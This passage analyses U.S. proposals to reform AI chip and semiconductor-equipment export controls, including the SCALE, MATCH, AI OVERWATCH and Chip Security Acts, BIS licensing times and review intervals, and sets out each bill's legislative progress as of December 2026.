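One proposal is to review the technical limits at fixed intervals. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, wrote a version of it into the U.S. House's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). Advisory committees, including one on chips and AI, would have to meet at least every 120 days. Each would send Congress and four departments an assessment every year, so lawmakers would know if BIS had ignored advice to change a limit. A fixed date would make it harder for BIS to delay a simple fix until a larger package was ready, as it did with high-bandwidth memory.

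A timetable would also help the people BIS is trying to stop, because buyers could place orders just before each review and chip designers could plan products around it.

A yearly review would not have caught Nvidia's A800 any sooner, because BIS released the original limit on October 7, 2022 and revised it on October 17, 2023. A committee meeting every 120 days would have met by February 4, 2023, three months after the A800 became public and before Nvidia introduced the H800. For the H20, a review in October 2024 would have come about six months before BIS restricted the chip by letter. But BIS issued large chip rules in December 2024 and January 2025 without restricting the H20, so a scheduled review would probably not have been enough.

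In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would adjust automatically as China's chipmaking improves (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). American companies could sell China chips slightly better than the best ones China's own factories make in commercial quantities. BIS would compare the chips on processing performance, performance density, the speed of links between chips and memory bandwidth, using a yearly intelligence assessment. Moolenaar also wanted to hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's.

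His later bill sets firmer numbers, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026). Companies could export chips with up to 110 percent of the performance of those that adversaries already make at scale. "At scale" can mean enough to meet a quarter of their annual demand. Officials would presume against approving any sale that would push adversaries' AI hardware above 5 percent of the American total. Commerce would publish the measurements behind the limit.

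The formula's great advantage is that it measures whether a sale gives Chinese buyers something they cannot make themselves, which is what the control is meant to prevent. Moolenaar also hoped that sales below the limit would keep China dependent on American hardware. Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously; groups await 'diffusion rule' successor* (2025) quoted an early critic who doubted this because China "desperately wants to avoid" such dependency. The Chinese government's later reluctance to allow H200 imports supports the critic's view.

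A bigger problem is that the formula needs a reliable count of Chinese chips. Moolenaar's letter used the official estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis soon put the number at 805,000, including 653,000 of the best model, the 910C. If Chinese companies wanted 2 million AI chips that year, a model could set the limit only if factories made at least 500,000 of it. The 910C would qualify on SemiAnalysis's estimate but not on the official one. Its total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,000 would put the limit near 13,200. Without the 910C, the limit would depend on an older Huawei chip with about half the TPP, so it would be about half as high. Either limit would have ruled out the H200, which has a TPP of 15,800.

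### Country-wide equipment controls and a smaller group of allies

Several experts want export controls on chipmaking machines to stop distinguishing between advanced and ordinary Chinese factories. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told a House hearing in November 2025 that Washington should restrict all equipment capable of advanced production anywhere in China, as Medill on the Hill reported. He also wanted to apply the foreign direct product rule to the 33 countries that BIS exempts from it. The MATCH Act, as introduced, similarly covered advanced tools for every foundry in an adversary country unless an American or allied company controlled the plant, according to FDD (2026).

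The argument for country-wide controls is strong because exporters know which country a machine is going to but often cannot tell which production line will use it. The memory maker CXMT reportedly bought years' worth of machines in 2024 while BIS was deciding whether to list it. A country-wide control would have covered the advanced machines among them without a listing. But the same machines also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which is one reason the Dutch government says the MATCH Act goes too far. McGuire's proposal would also use up BIS's leverage over the Dutch and Japanese, because BIS can withdraw their exemption only once.

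Another idea is for the few governments whose companies make this equipment to update their control lists together, without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has a veto. The closest legislative text is a U.S. House of Representatives (2026) amendment that would require a report describing any agreement with allies to "jointly control" the most important machines and naming the allies that had not adopted the controls.

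Some governments lack the legal power or the political will to impose new controls, Matt Borman said in a discussion at CSIS, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. Borman, who left BIS in 2025 after more than two decades, added that negotiated controls could "come out to be less than they started with". Agreed controls can also take months to come into force. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached their understanding on January 27, 2023, but the Japanese rule took effect 177 days later and the Dutch rule 217 days later. National procedures and grace periods caused most of that delay. A standing group would shorten it only if each member drafted its text before the group agreed and all members used the same effective date.

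### Engineers, teardowns and data tools

BIS could also employ a standing team of engineers with money to buy and take apart Chinese chips. None of the main bills would create one. Former BIS official Kevin Wolf urged the House committee to find ways to hire more subject experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a House committee report found that BIS had only one in-house Mandarin speaker and, at one point, only one employee who could operate the Federal Register system. The nearest official step is Under Secretary Kessler's request, described in Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, for money to hire "specialized engineers and technical experts".

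Private companies already publish teardowns, and they pay engineers more than BIS does. They identified SMIC's chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro within days, so a government team would have gained little there. But Huawei also got dies from TSMC through intermediaries. A government team that routinely took apart each new Ascend chip might have found those dies before October 2024, while TSMC was still making them.

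The proposal for modern data tools has the most detailed cost estimate. CSIS's 2022 report *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* describes analysts working mostly with Google searches and Excel. The main trade database was so unreliable that two identical searches could return different records. CSIS wanted BIS to combine company registries, customs records and government files in one system. BIS could then notice, for example, that a supposed tractor maker in Eastern Europe had the same phone number as a supplier to the Russian military.

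| Item in the CSIS estimate | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Data, software, specialist analysts and training, for five years | $25 million |
| 48 more enforcement positions to follow up the leads | $18.4 million |
| Secure space for classified work | $1.2 million |
| Total | $44.6 million |

CSIS based its $25 million estimate on interviews and on the cost of comparable systems at other agencies. It interviewed more than 50 people, but it did not itemize the sum or name the systems. The figure is plausible as an order of magnitude, but Congress should not treat it as an exact price. Accrete AI, an AI software company, helped pay for the study. CSIS also predicted that analysts would become five to ten times more productive. One interviewee said enforcement officers spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it. Reversing those shares would quadruple their time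 for analysis, so the rest of the predicted gain would have to come from faster analysis.

It is also out of date. Borman said that BIS made a "significant step up" in data analysis under President Biden, and that it most lacks information on goods leaving third countries. Congress has since raised BIS's yearly budget by $44 million, almost exactly the CSIS total, though the administration wanted most of the money for investigators. The Foundation for American Innovation suggested funding further increases with a modest fee on some license applications, so that the budget would rise with the workload. Congress would have to amend ECRA first, because the law forbids such fees.

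The Chip Security Act would produce another kind of data by having Commerce require location tracking, or some other way to monitor them, on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but on November 30 Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.

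Better data would probably have drawn attention to Megaspeed sooner. But in early December 2026 BIS had still not listed the company, about a year after officials began pressing Lutnick to act.

### Licensing times, comments and expiry dates

Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, have proposed a bill to address slow export licensing. Its text, which Meeks offered as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), says that Commerce "should" decide on license applications within 90 days. After 120 days, Commerce would have to give the applicant a reason for the delay. It would also have to report to Congress every quarter on how many applications were on hold, and on the average and median times for each country and control list entry. The Government Accountability Office would audit the process.

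These figures would largely settle the dispute over whether licensing takes two months or more than six. A count of applications on hold would also have shown whether BIS paused processing in early 2025, which Kessler reportedly denied. The main risk is that officials under pressure to decide quickly would check risky buyers less carefully. Officials returned 12 percent of applications without a decision in fiscal 2021 and might return more under that pressure, but the bill would also make BIS report that number.

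Only Congress would receive the quarterly reports. In its 2026 survey report, CSIS recommended going further by regularly publishing processing times and sending applicants automatic updates. It also wanted career staff to decide more of the routine cases.

None of these bills sets a deadline for answering public comments on a rule. Such a deadline would make BIS deal with errors while companies were still adapting, but it would take up staff time, because the people who answer comments also write the rules. A 180-day limit would have required BIS to answer the comments on the Affiliates Rule by April 27, 2026, six months before it extended the stay without having considered them. The limit would have been less useful for the remote-access rule, because data centers need their licenses 29 days after comments close. BIS could also miss the deadline without much consequence, because ECRA keeps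 most disputes over export rules out of court.

An expiry date would have more force. McCaul's House bill would cancel an "is informed" letter unless BIS published it or wrote its terms into a regulation within 60 days of issuing a license under the letter. The office of Senator Kevin Cramer, who introduced the Senate version, describes the 60-day deadline without mentioning the license. Under the House text, a letter would never expire if BIS refused every application, and BIS would have a reason to delay the first approval.

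A deadline counted from the letter would have required BIS to publish or drop the H20 restriction by June 8, 2025, whereas the House text would have started the count only with the August licenses. That deadline would not have affected the 2022 restriction on the A100 and H100, because a public rule replaced it after 56 days. BIS may have good reasons to keep some letters secret, especially if they rely on intelligence. But companies are now receiving letters for products other than chips and design software. Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) notes that the AI developer Anthropic suspended access to two of its models after receiving one.

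Expiry dates for interim rules are riskier. If interim rules lapsed after a year, the AI Diffusion Rule would have disappeared in January 2026, ten months before BIS removed it. But the rule requiring chipmakers to presume that advanced chips are restricted, which BIS still needs, would have lapsed the same week. That rule's status was unclear enough that Moolenaar asked the agency in August to confirm it was in effect, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). Requiring BIS to publish a short annual notice listing the interim rules it is keeping would remove the doubt without risking the accidental loss of a rule.

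### Few stable controls or frequent tightening

Some critics think BIS already writes too many rules. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares chips with commercial satellites, which Congress put under the export rules for weapons in 1998. He voted for that measure. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he expects the same to happen with AI chips. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Borman was milder, saying in the CSIS discussion that controls should cover what matters and what governments can effectively control, and that imposing them is much easier than predicting their consequences.

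The satellite comparison is a fair warning about parts that foreign suppliers can replace. It explains less about Huawei, because the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that the United States allows.

Defenders of frequent tightening point out that buyers and chip designers adapt. Former officials told CSIS in 2022 that the Russian or Chinese military could set up a shell company in days and that the US government could take years to expose it. If BIS had left the October 2022 limit unchanged for the sake of stability, Nvidia could have kept selling China the H800, which has three times the TPP of the A800. But buyers rush to place orders whenever they see a revision coming, as happened with high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

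Whether controls should be few and stable depends on the product. That approach works well for EUV lithography machines, where the restriction has lasted for years because only ASML makes them and SMIC has found no equivalent. It works badly for chips restricted by a numerical limit, because a designer can get under the limit within weeks.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write numerical limits for chips into law and delay changes to them. According to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a summary of the House version, officials could change the limits only 18 months after a required strategy document, and only if a committee approved by majority vote. PolicyRisk reports a 24-month wait in the Senate version. An 18-month freeze on the October 2022 limit would have lasted until April 2024, almost six months after BIS closed the gap that had allowed A800 exports. The bill's limits are broader than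 the old ones, though, and cover memory bandwidth above 1,400 gigabytes per second, which the H20 far exceeds. BIS could probably also restrict a new chip under its other powers during the freeze.

### What Congress and the administration have taken up

By early December 2026 none of these bills had become law. The AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts were closest to passage. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding them to the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Both chambers still had to pass that bill.

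| Proposal | Nearest measure | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip limits set in law | AI OVERWATCH Act | House committee approved it 42–2; negotiators accepted it for the defense bill |
| Country-wide equipment controls | MATCH Act | Negotiators accepted it for the defense bill |
| Limits set by formula | SCALE Act | Introduced in April |
| Regular technical assessments; expiry of letters | McCaul's bill | House committee approved it 43–1; Senate version introduced |
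| Licensing deadlines and reports | Meeks and Issa's bill | House committee approved it 44–0 |
| Modern computer systems | A House bill on BIS's IT | House committee approved it in April |
| Technical experts | Fiscal 2027 budget request | Kessler defended it in Congress in July |
| Deadlines for comments; expiry of interim rules | None of the main bills | No progress |

Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports the first vote, and LegiScan's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026) reports the unanimous vote. Govly (2026) reports that the committee approved the computer systems bill.

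The procedural bills won almost every vote in committee, but the three measures going into the defense bill mostly add controls. In June McCaul and Meeks each offered their bills as amendments to the House version of the defense bill. McCaul's amendment dropped a requirement to send Congress the minutes of the advisory committees' meetings. Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, so it could still include some of these provisions.

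The White House has become somewhat more open to the control bills. In January its AI adviser, David Sacks, endorsed a post saying that AI OVERWATCH "handicaps" the president. By November the White House had added provisions on Chinese use of data centers abroad to that bill, and officials had given technical advice on the MATCH Act, but the administration had endorsed neither bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If the defense bill fails, sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress, which convenes on January 3. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become Speaker of the House, supports the chip provisions.
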